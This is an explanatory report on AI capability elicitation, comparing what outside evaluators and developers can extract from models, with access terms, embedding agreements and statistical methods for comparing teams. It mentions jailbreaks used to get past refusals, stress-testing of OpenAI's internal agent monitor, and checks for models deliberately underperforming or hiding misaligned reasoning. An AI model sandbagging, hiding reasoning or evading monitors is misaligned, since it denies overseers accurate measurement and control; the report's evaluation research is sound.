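# Do Outside Evaluators Find AI Performance Gains That Developers Lack?

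## What elicitation is and why it matters who does it better

Elicitation is the work of getting the best performance out of an AI model after it has been trained. The term is mostly used for large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training produces a large file of numbers, called the model's weights. How well the model then performs a task depends a good deal on how the request is worded, which tools the model can use, and how much computation is allowed for each attempt, so the same weights can fail a test under one set-up and pass it under another.

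A test for dangerous abilities understates what a model can do if a better set-up exists than the one the test used. The elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluation measured and what the same model can do with better elicitation. Some testers work for the developer, the company that trained the model. Others are outside evaluators, meaning non-profits, firms and government institutes that test models they did not train. Outside evaluators publish some of their methods, so developers might learn how to get more out of a model from research meant to show how dangerous it is. That depends on whether outsiders ever find something that developers lack.

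### One model, several scores

Suppose somebody photographs sixty shop receipts and asks a model how much the household spent on food in March. Given only the photos and that question, the model may misread faded digits, count dishwasher tablets as food and get the sum wrong. A better prompt (the text a person gives the model) would ask it to list every item with its price and category before adding anything up. A tool such as a Python interpreter, which runs code, would also help because the model would no longer have to do the addition itself.

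The next method is to add a scaffold, software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions. Here the scaffold opens the receipts one at a time, stores what the model read, compares the total with the bank statement and has the model check again where the two differ. Each step uses tokens, the pieces of text, about a word each, that models process. A token budget is the most tokens a model may process on one attempt at a task, and on a small budget the work might stop at receipt twenty. Finally, somebody could fine-tune the model by training it a little further on a few thousand receipts that people have already sorted, which, unlike the other methods, changes the model's weights.

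Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it works on a task. A larger token budget allows more of it, as does making many attempts and keeping the best. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists repeated attempts alongside prompts, tools, scaffolds and set-ups in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. The institute writes that research indicates elicitation can improve performance about as much as multiplying the training compute by five to twenty.

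Post-training is training after the first large training run. It includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Developers do most post-training themselves before release, so the line between post-training and elicitation is somewhat unclear. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) counts fine-tuning among an evaluator's elicitation methods, but when a developer fine-tunes its next version, most people would call it building the model. The paper also lists two less obvious methods: adjusting settings such as temperature, which controls how varied the model's output is, and breaking the safeguards that keep users away from certain abilities.

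Developers describe elicitation in much the same way. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "harness" for what this report calls a scaffold, and gives the example of a harness that preserves the state of the work and retries failed actions. A model using it may finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler harness. The company defines maximum elicitation as a search for the strongest credible performance under a defined budget. The definition needs to include the budget because a score that is still rising when the tokens run out is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

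A model's measured performance also depends on how people work with it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recounts two trials in medical diagnosis. In a 2024 randomized trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points above physicians with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the conventional group. A follow-up trial used the same cases and scoring rubric, but had the clinician and the AI assess each case independently before the AI wrote a synthesis of both assessments. Clinicians scored 82 to 85 per cent with this workflow, against 75 per cent with conventional resources. This is elicitation only in a loose sense, since part of the improvement came from how people used the model's answers. But a tester who had seen only the first trial would have concluded that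 the model was of little use to doctors.

The concern for safety policy is that someone may improve a model's performance after it is tested. METR (2024), an evaluator introduced below, advised adding a safety margin to test results to allow for such improvements. The developer might make them before the next round of evaluation, or malicious or reckless outsiders might, particularly if they had stolen the weights.

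### Who tests models from outside

Six organisations come up again and again:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit, funded by donations, known for measuring what AI agents can do on a computer. An agent is a model that takes actions over many steps instead of only answering.
- Apollo Research, a public benefit corporation since 2026, tests for scheming, which Apollo Research's *About Apollo* describes as AI systems covertly pursuing misaligned objectives.
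- Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a security firm. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes controlled simulations that test models for misuse in cyber operations.
- SecureBio works on biological risk. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a member of its AI team gives the main goal as measuring the abilities of leading models that matter for biosecurity.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, until February 2025 the AI Safety Institute) tests leading models for the British government, in areas that include chemical, biological and cyber misuse.
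- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) sits within the Department of Commerce. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* put its count at more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that remained unreleased.

Before a release, the developer gives an outside evaluator access to an early version of the model, sometimes with its safeguards reduced or removed, and the evaluator tries to find out how much the model can do in the evaluator's own field. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes this open-ended testing from methodology review and expert probing. In a methodology review, outsiders check how the developer ran its own tests. In expert probing, specialists try the model on problems from their own work and fill in a survey about how much it helped.

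Not all testing involves much elicitation. UK AISI's 2024 plan began with automated tests that take a few days. If those found something concerning, staff would do manual elicitation tailored to the model, and in serious cases several weeks of expert attacks and perhaps studies with human participants. The institute designed its tests and drafted its reports before it had access to the model, then finalised the prompts and tool set-ups afterwards. It wrote that it still had a long way to go before it could claim to come near the best performance a well-motivated actor could achieve.

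Nobody asks these organisations to outdo the developer, either. UK AISI gives other reasons for outside testing: to verify companies' claims independently, to help them improve their safeguards, to advance the science of evaluation and to keep the government informed. An evaluator can do all of that well without finding a technique that the developer lacks, and any it does find is a by-product, possibly an unwelcome one.

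Good testing makes this by-product more likely, though. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argued that evaluators face a dilemma. Either their tests miss the relevant capabilities and build unwarranted confidence, or the evaluators are doing competitive elicitation work in public. The dilemma is real, but how much harm the public work does depends on what developers already have.

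### The question and three comparisons

The question is whether outside evaluators ever get a gain out of a model that the developer had not found and was not about to find. If the developer's own staff would have found the same method a week later, the outsider has only brought it forward by a week, which adds very little. The question also needs to specify a date and a particular gain, because "outsiders are better at elicitation" is too vague to check.

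It is not obvious whether developers or outside evaluators should be better at elicitation. Apollo Research says that developers have substantially more context and expertise for investigating their own training runs than third parties can feasibly build up, but that outside evaluators can pool specialist expertise and spread it across several developers. Apollo is writing about scheming, but both points plausibly apply to elicitation too. Access, time and computing power further complicate the comparison.

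People debating who is better at elicitation tend to switch between three questions that can have different answers: who reaches the higher score overall, who finds a particular improvement first, and who publishes it.

An evaluator whose scaffold scores lower than the developer's can still have found an improvement the developer lacks. In the receipts example, the developer's scaffold might get 90 households in 100 right and the evaluator's 75. But the evaluator's scaffold, though cruder in most ways, might check the total against the bank statement, which nobody at the developer has thought of doing. Adding that check to the developer's scaffold might raise its score from 90 to 93.

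An evaluator could also beat a developer's published figure without discovering anything the developer didn't know. The developer may have used the same method internally for months but published a figure from a plain set-up, perhaps to compare it with figures for older models.

Publication is a poor record of discovery because developers and evaluators both withhold findings. At the most restricted of the six confidentiality levels in METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model's capabilities, and they refer to it by codename. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has released require evaluators to get its written approval before publishing, and they treat anything an evaluator finds by using an unreleased model as confidential. An evaluator could therefore find a gain first but publish it after others do, or never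 publish it.

Developers also share knowledge with evaluators. OpenAI says it gives evaluators specific maximum-elicitation guidance, and UK AISI has asked developers for information about elicitation techniques. An evaluator that follows such advice may publish a high score and a full description of a method that may have come from the developer.

### Four states of an outside finding

A finding's usefulness depends on who already had it. There are four possibilities, and they apply equally to findings by independent builders, meaning researchers or firms outside the developer that improve a model's results without being its evaluator.

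| State of the finding | Who had it already | Can it add to a developer's capabilities? | Who else can learn from its publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to every developer | No developer | Yes, for any developer that learns of it | Governments, users, other researchers |
| New to some developers | At least one developer | Yes, for those that lacked it | Governments, users, other researchers |
| Known to developers but unpublished | Every developer that could use it | No | Governments, users, and rivals curious about each other's models |
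| Already public | Anyone who follows the field | No | Hardly anyone, except as confirmation |

The third column is included because a method raises a developer's capabilities only if the developer would otherwise have gone without it, at least for a while. Spillover, an increase in AI capability caused by research done for safety purposes, therefore requires at least one developer that lacked the finding. Even then, spillover happens only if somebody at the company notices the result and the method still works on the next model, whose training may have made it pointless.

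An evaluator's finding can be new to some developers even if the developer whose model was tested already knew it, and this is easy to overlook. Suppose an evaluator tests the leading company's model and publishes a technique that the company has used for a year. The company learns nothing, but a competitor that lacked the technique can now adopt it. That narrows the gap between the leader and the others, even though the most capable model gets no better.

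When outside evaluators publish a finding that developers already knew but had not published, it does not improve the developers' technique, but it can still change what other people do. A government that had relied on a low published score learns that the model is more capable than it thought, and giving governments that kind of understanding is a stated purpose of CAISI's agreements. Users learn how to get better work out of the product, and some of those users will be the malicious ones that METR's safety margin allows for. A rival that already has the method learns how well a competitor's model performs with it, which could affect what the rival builds next.

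Findings can also reach developers without being published. Evaluators report back to the companies whose models they test, and NIST says that CAISI's agreements support information-sharing and "driving voluntary product improvements". A private report can therefore add to the tested company's capabilities if it describes a gain the company didn't know about.

Applying the four states to real cases takes care because one finding often has several parts. A developer may know that retrying failed steps helps, but not that it helps enormously on one kind of cyber task. Only the size of the effect is then new to the developer, but learning this may persuade the company to put people on it. A finding's state can also change over time, since a trick that no developer had in January may be in every product by June. And a paper about a method new to every developer can read the same as one about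 a method they have all used in-house for a year, because its writers may have had no way to find out whether developers already used it.

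## What developers and outside evaluators each have to work with

Developers start with nearly every advantage in elicitation. They hold the weights, have far more computing power than any evaluator, and can work on a model for months before anyone outside sees it. The table shows which side usually has the advantage on each input, though contracts vary a good deal.

| Input | Usually favours | Elicitation it opens up |
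|---|---|---|
| Weights and fine-tuning | Developer | Further training on the task; changes to the model's internal state |
| Versions without refusal training | Developer | Tests of harmful tasks without first getting round refusals |
| Visible reasoning | Developer | Diagnosing failed runs, then fixing the prompt or tool |
| Compute | Developer | Larger token budgets, many attempts, repeated experiments |
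| Days of access | Developer, before release | Scaffolds built for the particular model |
| Staff | Developer | Several methods tried at once |
| Knowledge of training | Developer | Prompts and tools like those the model trained with |
| Domain experts | Evaluators, in their own fields | Specialist prompts, tools and worked examples |
| Classified information | Government evaluators | Tasks modelled on real attackers |
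| Experience with several developers' models | Evaluators | Methods carried over from one model to another |

Evaluators can still find performance gains with few of these inputs. Anyone who can send text to a model can try a new prompt, which takes very little time or money. Restricted access limits evaluators more when it rules out a whole method. For example, an evaluator who can't fine-tune a model can't find out what fine-tuning would have done.

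### Access to the model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluator's resources into access to the model, information about it, and time. It grades access to the model as black-box, grey-box or white-box, according to how much of the model's inner workings the evaluator can see.

With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, which is enough to test prompts, tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts. Black-box access also includes things that ordinary customers don't get: copies of the model saved partway through training (checkpoints), the raw text of its reasoning, the ability to turn off safety filters, and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests.

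When a model refuses a task in a test of dangerous abilities, such as helping to plan a cyberattack, the tester can't tell whether it also lacks the skill. Without a helpful-only version of the model, the tester has to spend part of a short evaluation on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around refusals. Being able to read the model's reasoning also saves time. It may show that the model gave up because a tool returned an error, so the tester can repair the tool. A tester who sees only the final answer may record the same run as a lack of ability.

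Grey-box access also lets an evaluator fine-tune the model on their own data and see some of its internals, including the probability it assigned to each possible next token. These probabilities show how likely the model was to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, so the evaluator doesn't have to ask it a hundred times. They make the measurement more precise, but only fine-tuning improves the model's performance. White-box access adds full use of activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes a text) and gradients (which show how changing each number would change the result). It also lets the evaluator design the fine-tuning objective.

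Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often get only black-box access. Any gains they find must therefore come mostly from prompts, tools, scaffolds and longer runs. These are also the easiest methods to copy from a published description, so the restriction limits what evaluators discover but does little to stop their discoveries from spreading.

Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator with token probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design, and a leaked fine-tuning dataset could help someone remove the safeguards. The paper suggests that companies could run grey- and white-box tools through an interface that keeps the weights on their own servers.

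Information is graded separately, as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. At the minimal level, an evaluator learns the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request) and which tools the released model will have, and gets brief assertions about the developer's own tests, including its elicitation techniques. The evaluator learns how the developer's agent scaffold works only at the comprehensive level. Below that level, an evaluator has to build a scaffold without knowing what the developer has already tried, and may spend a week repeating that work.

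### The terms of the EU code

The paper's scheme is partly meant to define the word "appropriate" in the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's safety and security chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to test for serious risks with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their testing must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and the scaffolds and tools the model will have in expected use.

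They must also bring in independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model already assessed. The other is for a company that searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. The evaluators are to receive:

- adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, the raw scores behind its choice of words, its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only one if it exists;
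- information such as the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past evaluation results, again as appropriate;
- time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, with the example that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods;
- enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and re-runs, along with enough staff and engineering support to find the bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score.

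The same list applies to the company's own evaluation teams, so the two sides formally work on equal terms, but a company has plenty of room for interpretation. The 20 days are an example, not a fixed minimum, and the glossary allows "appropriate" to mean accepted best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to three access levels: black-box access with minimal information (AL1), grey-box access with substantial information (AL2) and white-box access with comprehensive information (AL3). They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in capability and AL3 for a step change. Under their interpretation, which has no official standing, a company could sometimes comply with the code without offering any fine-tuning.

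Another clause bars signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's express permission. Its stated purpose is to protect the integrity of the tests, but it would also protect the evaluator's techniques. A developer that read the logs could learn a new prompting trick or a better way of handling errors before the evaluator published anything.

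### What OpenAI told METR, and on what terms

For a November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, METR sent the company a checklist of questions about the model's training and abilities. According to the summary of answers in METR's report, OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results. OpenAI also said it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to "drastically improve performance".

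If that last assertion was true, METR started with OpenAI's most powerful methods, and anything it found would have added to them. But because of the word "drastically", the assertion could be true even if OpenAI had withheld a dozen methods worth a few points each, which together could matter a lot. METR did not verify any of the assertions and took them as true for its assessment.

The evaluation took two weeks, but METR had a version it could rely on for much less of that time. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second checkpoint was final. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that the tests should ideally be re-run. The results for the final model date from after this warning, and METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

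OpenAI also gave METR a version with visible reasoning, but did not guarantee that it would keep no record of METR's traffic. METR checked 81 transcripts from such versions for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming and found none. METR did not yet have the model's reasoning for all of its main tests.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. Both sides informally understood that the review was only for confidential material, and METR writes that the review changed none of its conclusions. METR also warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. A technique that METR learned from OpenAI could therefore have affected its results without appearing in the report.

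Compute doesn't seem to have limited METR's results. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget so far, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold and under an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold. METR couldn't run both scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, and it suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for somewhat different work. So METR had the better set-up for its own tests despite having fewer resources of almost every kind than OpenAI, but this doesn't show that OpenAI lacked an equally good scaffold in-house.

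### Days, computing power and staff

External evaluators had about a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. They write that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold for the particular model or repeat failed runs. Evaluators are mostly limited to basic prompting and tools they already have.

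The durations in UK AISI's 2024 testing plan give a sense of what fits into a week:

| Tier | Work involved | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days; one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| 2, standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attack strategies, some expert probing | One to two weeks |
| 3, elevated | Full expert attacks, possibly studies with human participants | Several weeks |

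The institute called this its ideal end state, and its practice may have changed since. Tailored elicitation begins only at the second tier, so an evaluator with one week would barely reach it. This helps explain why the institute thought it fell so far short of what a motivated actor could achieve, since an attacker with a released or stolen model can keep trying for months.

Careful elicitation also uses up test tasks. UK AISI develops its methods on one set of tasks and measures the result on another, because a scaffold tuned on the test tasks would overstate the model's ability. A small team with forty good cyber tasks may therefore have only twenty left for measurement.

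By July 2026 some testers were complaining that conditions had worsened. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, they described having days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and its usage caps kept them from running large evaluations in the time they had. The tests were also getting expensive. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, said one proposed cyber benchmark would require him to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blamed much of this on access being voluntary, because evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies that grant it. Axios did not measure how common the short testing periods were.

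The developer has the biggest time advantage before release. Afterwards, an outside evaluator can work on the public version for as long as it likes, though with the safety filters on and at its own expense. By then the developer's best staff may well have moved on to the next model. An outsider who spends three months on a model that its developer considers finished could plausibly find a gain the developer missed, though that gain might no longer matter for the next model.

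### Outsiders with no special access

METR and UK AISI are unusual among outsiders in having any of this. Most third-party assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). When developers do share more, it is usually under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

Academic researchers often work with older models as well. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly works, for papers on language models dated from January 2022 to 1 April 2026. The search found 112,303 candidates, from which a classifier selected 18,574 that evaluated models. *Frontier Lag* then compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available when the researchers ran their tests. It measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale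 that combines results from many benchmarks and puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

Among the 12,668 papers that the audit could score, the median gap to the best model at the time of testing was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap was also growing by 4.07 points a year (95 per cent confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45). Some of the lag comes from slow publication cycles, but because the audit measured the gap at the time of testing, a paper does not count as behind just because it waited a year in peer review.

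The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4 per cent of the papers available in full text gave the date of their tests, and many of the other dates had to be estimated. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. That is about a third of the headline figure, though it still puts the typical paper behind the frontier. Researchers who record their dates may also be more careful about choosing a current model, so the smaller gap may not apply to the whole literature.

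The papers reported elicitation poorly. Only 21.2 per cent of the full-text papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, stated whether reasoning was turned on. Even so, an estimated 52.5 per cent of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any experiment with a newer model, and they caution that findings from older models are not necessarily wrong. A technique developed on last year's model might still work on this year's. But a researcher who tests an old model with a plain prompt is very unlikely to beat the developer's own elicitation, and the audit suggests that much academic testing looks like this. Not all of these papers were attempts to find new gains, so their failure to find any doesn't show that outsiders can't.

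### Where outsiders know more

Large developers hire biologists and penetration testers, but a specialist evaluator may have more experts in a given field, or people who have spent years designing tests in it. These experts can apply their knowledge directly to eliciting better performance from a model. For example, a virologist might know which database a colleague would consult before answering a question, and add it to the model's tools.

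Government evaluators also have information that companies can't easily get. UK AISI notes that detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors and paths to harm, and it counts national-security expertise among the particular strengths of state bodies. Such knowledge mostly helps an evaluator choose the right task. If a government knows which software a criminal group uses, it can test a model with that software and may find a level of performance that the developer never looked for. The gain would be narrow, though, and the government probably wouldn't publish it.

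Experience across companies seems more likely to produce general improvements. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), while each of those companies mainly has a customer's access to its rivals' models. An evaluator that has watched one company's model recover from errors after a small change to the scaffold can try the same change on the next company's model. This can improve elicitation for the second company but leak the first company's trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues list such transfer among the security risks, because evaluators might inadvertently carry tacit knowledge about one company's systems to another.

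There is some evidence that outsiders given good access notice things a developer has missed, despite the developer's greater resources. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misaligned behaviour. METR reported in October 2026 that they had found a number of novel vulnerabilities. However, looking for holes in a safeguard, where one success is enough, is a different task from raising a model's performance.

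### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. This could give evaluators much of what they lack, most importantly knowledge of how the companies train their models.

The companies worried about what evaluators might take with them. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, on 5 October both were still seeking strict control over publication, although talks with Anthropic had progressed within days. One measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

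METR began embedding staff at Anthropic that month. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices.

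Other evaluators at Anthropic get less access. SecureBio is in the lowest of three access tiers, which covers narrow investigations and requires Anthropic's approval to publish. It has the biological expertise that a general evaluator lacks, so for now Anthropic has not combined the deepest access with the most specialised knowledge, though it says it may expand SecureBio's role. Staffing is also limited. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, a security consultant predicted that six people would spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents.

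Embedded evaluators may also lose some of the benefit of working with several companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. The METR team works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. If one of the six learns a useful elicitation method at Anthropic, the rest of METR may never hear of it.

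OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR and two other research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is to place a team of six inside the company for four months, while Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks. Depending on the assessment, evaluators can get checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with the researchers responsible. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge, because the projects are short, evaluators can't access the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which staff they may talk to.

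Conversations with staff matter because much of what a developer knows about elicitation may never be written down. Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Relations between staff and evaluators were already tense. OpenAI had fired three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this.

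The first projects at OpenAI concern alignment and safeguards, not peak performance. METR may run elicitation experiments on checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but these are meant to bring out misaligned behaviour that the company's own tests missed. The evaluators could still find a way to make the model more capable, and they would be better placed than any earlier outside team to ask whether OpenAI already knew about it.

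## How to measure an elicitation gain and compare two teams fairly

Researchers have to show that a gain exists before they can ask whether a developer already knew about it. If one team's set-up passes 40 per cent of a set of tasks and another's passes 50 per cent, the second team may have found a better method. It may also have had a newer version of the model, paid for more tokens, practised on the test tasks or been lucky.

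No binding standard exists for ruling out these other explanations. Consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge" in January 2026, according to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Still, the published advice mostly agrees. METR wrote guidelines for elicitation in 2024, and UK AISI has a protocol and checklist for its own researchers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, drew on that protocol in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

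### The procedure in order

Adapted to a contest between two teams, the advice comes to eight steps:

1. Fix the model version. Both teams should also use the same provider, because providers may serve the same model with different context lengths or degrees of compression. The tasks need a fixed version too. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, its estimates for existing models changed somewhat.
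2. Choose the baseline, which is the set-up that the new method has to beat. An outsider who claims to have improved on the developer should start from the best set-up the developer has made available.
3. Split the tasks. The network suggests 2 to 5 tasks for free exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final test, with no task in more than one set.
4. Match the token budgets, along with any setting that controls how long the model reasons.
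5. Iterate on the development tasks. Each team can change its prompts, tools and scaffold as often as it likes, but should record every change and its effect. UK AISI has its researchers report negative results as well as positive ones.
6. Run the test once, with all settings decided beforehand. This can include several attempts at each task if the team planned them.
7. Read the failures, since an average score doesn't show whether the model lacked a skill or a tool crashed.
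8. Report the uncertainty, with the number of tasks and attempts behind it.

The split in step 3 is a compromise, and the network calls its percentages a rule of thumb. With 200 tasks, those percentages leave 40 to 60 for the test. If a team's true success rate is 50%, its score on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so two equally good teams could easily score ten points apart.

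According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff choose a scaffold and fix obvious faults on a small development set, then run a larger test set with six attempts per task. This makes the measurement more precise but leaves fewer tasks for development. This split suits an evaluator who mostly adapts existing scaffolds better than one who hopes to invent a new method.

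Repeated attempts reduce only the noise from the model's own randomness. A thousand attempts at the same 50 tasks would show very precisely how well a set-up does on those tasks, but not how it would do on similar ones. NIST tested a statistical technique, the generalised linear mixed model, on results from 22 language models and found that it often quantified uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

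### Which failures to repair

METR's 2024 guidelines describe how to estimate what a model could do with moderate further elicitation, without doing all of that work. Evaluators start with basic fine-tuning and the best scaffold and tools they have, then sort the remaining failures by how easy they would be to fix.

| Kind of failure | Example | On the development tasks | On the test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
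| Spurious: unrelated to ability, with a fix that works almost everywhere | The agent software cuts off the task instructions | Fix it | Fix and re-run, patch and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Make a good-faith effort to improve it | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off: easy to fix here, but the fix may do harm elsewhere | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix at least the five most important types, or decide to repair such failures wherever they occur | Leave what remains, or repair it if that was the decision |

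METR counts ethical refusals as spurious failures because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. An attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject should be able to spot and correct a spurious behavioural failure. Such failures also tend to recur in the same direction. Training can correct a model that always underestimates a task's difficulty, but a model that underestimates some tasks and overestimates others probably can't judge difficulty.

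Reading and sorting enough runs takes a lot of work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts from the institute's own tests, in which staff found problems including refusals and faulty tool use.

The rules need adapting before two teams can use them to compare scores. METR worries mainly about evaluators who underestimate a dangerous model, so it treats a score that falls after exclusions and re-runs as a sign of gaming. But a team that claims a new gain has an incentive to overstate its score. If it counts eight refusals out of 200 runs as successes and its rival doesn't, it gains four percentage points without any improvement in performance. Both teams should follow the same repair rules, ideally applied by somebody who doesn't know which team produced each transcript. Fixing the fault and finishing the run is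 also safer than counting the run as a success, because the model might have failed later.

METR wants the evaluators to finish by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. It suggests checking this afterward by having another team try to beat the result. That is almost exactly the experiment needed to find out whether outsiders can improve on a developer's elicitation. However, METR accepts that a second team trying 100 strategies might find one that gives a large gain within a week. The first team only has to vouch that no known approach would predictably do so.

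METR also suggests trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Good elicitation should recover the full score without the password. Evaluators can check this because they know the full score, which they never do with a new model. METR had not yet run a full evaluation under these guidelines when it published them, and it called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

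### Two teams with 200 tasks each

In an invented example, Team A and Team B test the same model on 200 tasks each. Team A's set-up solves 80 (40 per cent) and Team B's solves 100 (50 per cent). The standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points. Dividing the ten-point gap by this gives a z-score of about 2.0, just over the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. If the two set-ups were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance slightly less than one time in twenty.

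Then Team A learns that Team B allowed four times as many tokens per attempt. Team A reruns its own set-up with that budget, changing nothing else, and solves 92 tasks.

| Comparison | Team A | Team B | Gap | z | 95% confidence interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team B has four times the tokens | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 2.0 | 0.3 to 19.7 points |
| Equal tokens | 46% | 50% | 4 points | 0.8 | −5.8 to 13.8 points |

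Team B's larger token budget accounted for six of the original ten points. With equal budgets, the gap is four points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 42 per cent of the time. Team B did get more out of the model, since test-time compute is a form of elicitation, but a developer could do the same just by raising the token budget. This result gives little reason to think that Team B's prompts or scaffold are better.

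The result also doesn't show that outside evaluators are no better. With 200 tasks per team, a test like this has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 14 points. Detecting a true gap of four points as reliably would take roughly 2,400 tasks per team. METR's time horizon estimates are based on "over a hundred" tasks. An outsider could find a method that adds three or four points and be unable to prove it on a suite of that size.

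Comparing results task by task helps if both teams ran the same 200 tasks. Suppose that, with equal budgets, Team B solved nine tasks that Team A failed, and Team A solved one that Team B failed. That is a gap of eight tasks, and a split this lopsided would happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. If the numbers were 44 and 36 instead, the same gap would be very little evidence of a real difference. The gap between the teams' headline percentages is the same in both cases, so teams should publish the result for every task.

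### Training compute as a common unit

Ten points on a coding test and ten points on a biology test may be very different amounts of progress. To compare them, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which the developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique. The calculation has four steps:

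1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure its score with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the compute needed to train a model that reaches the second score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

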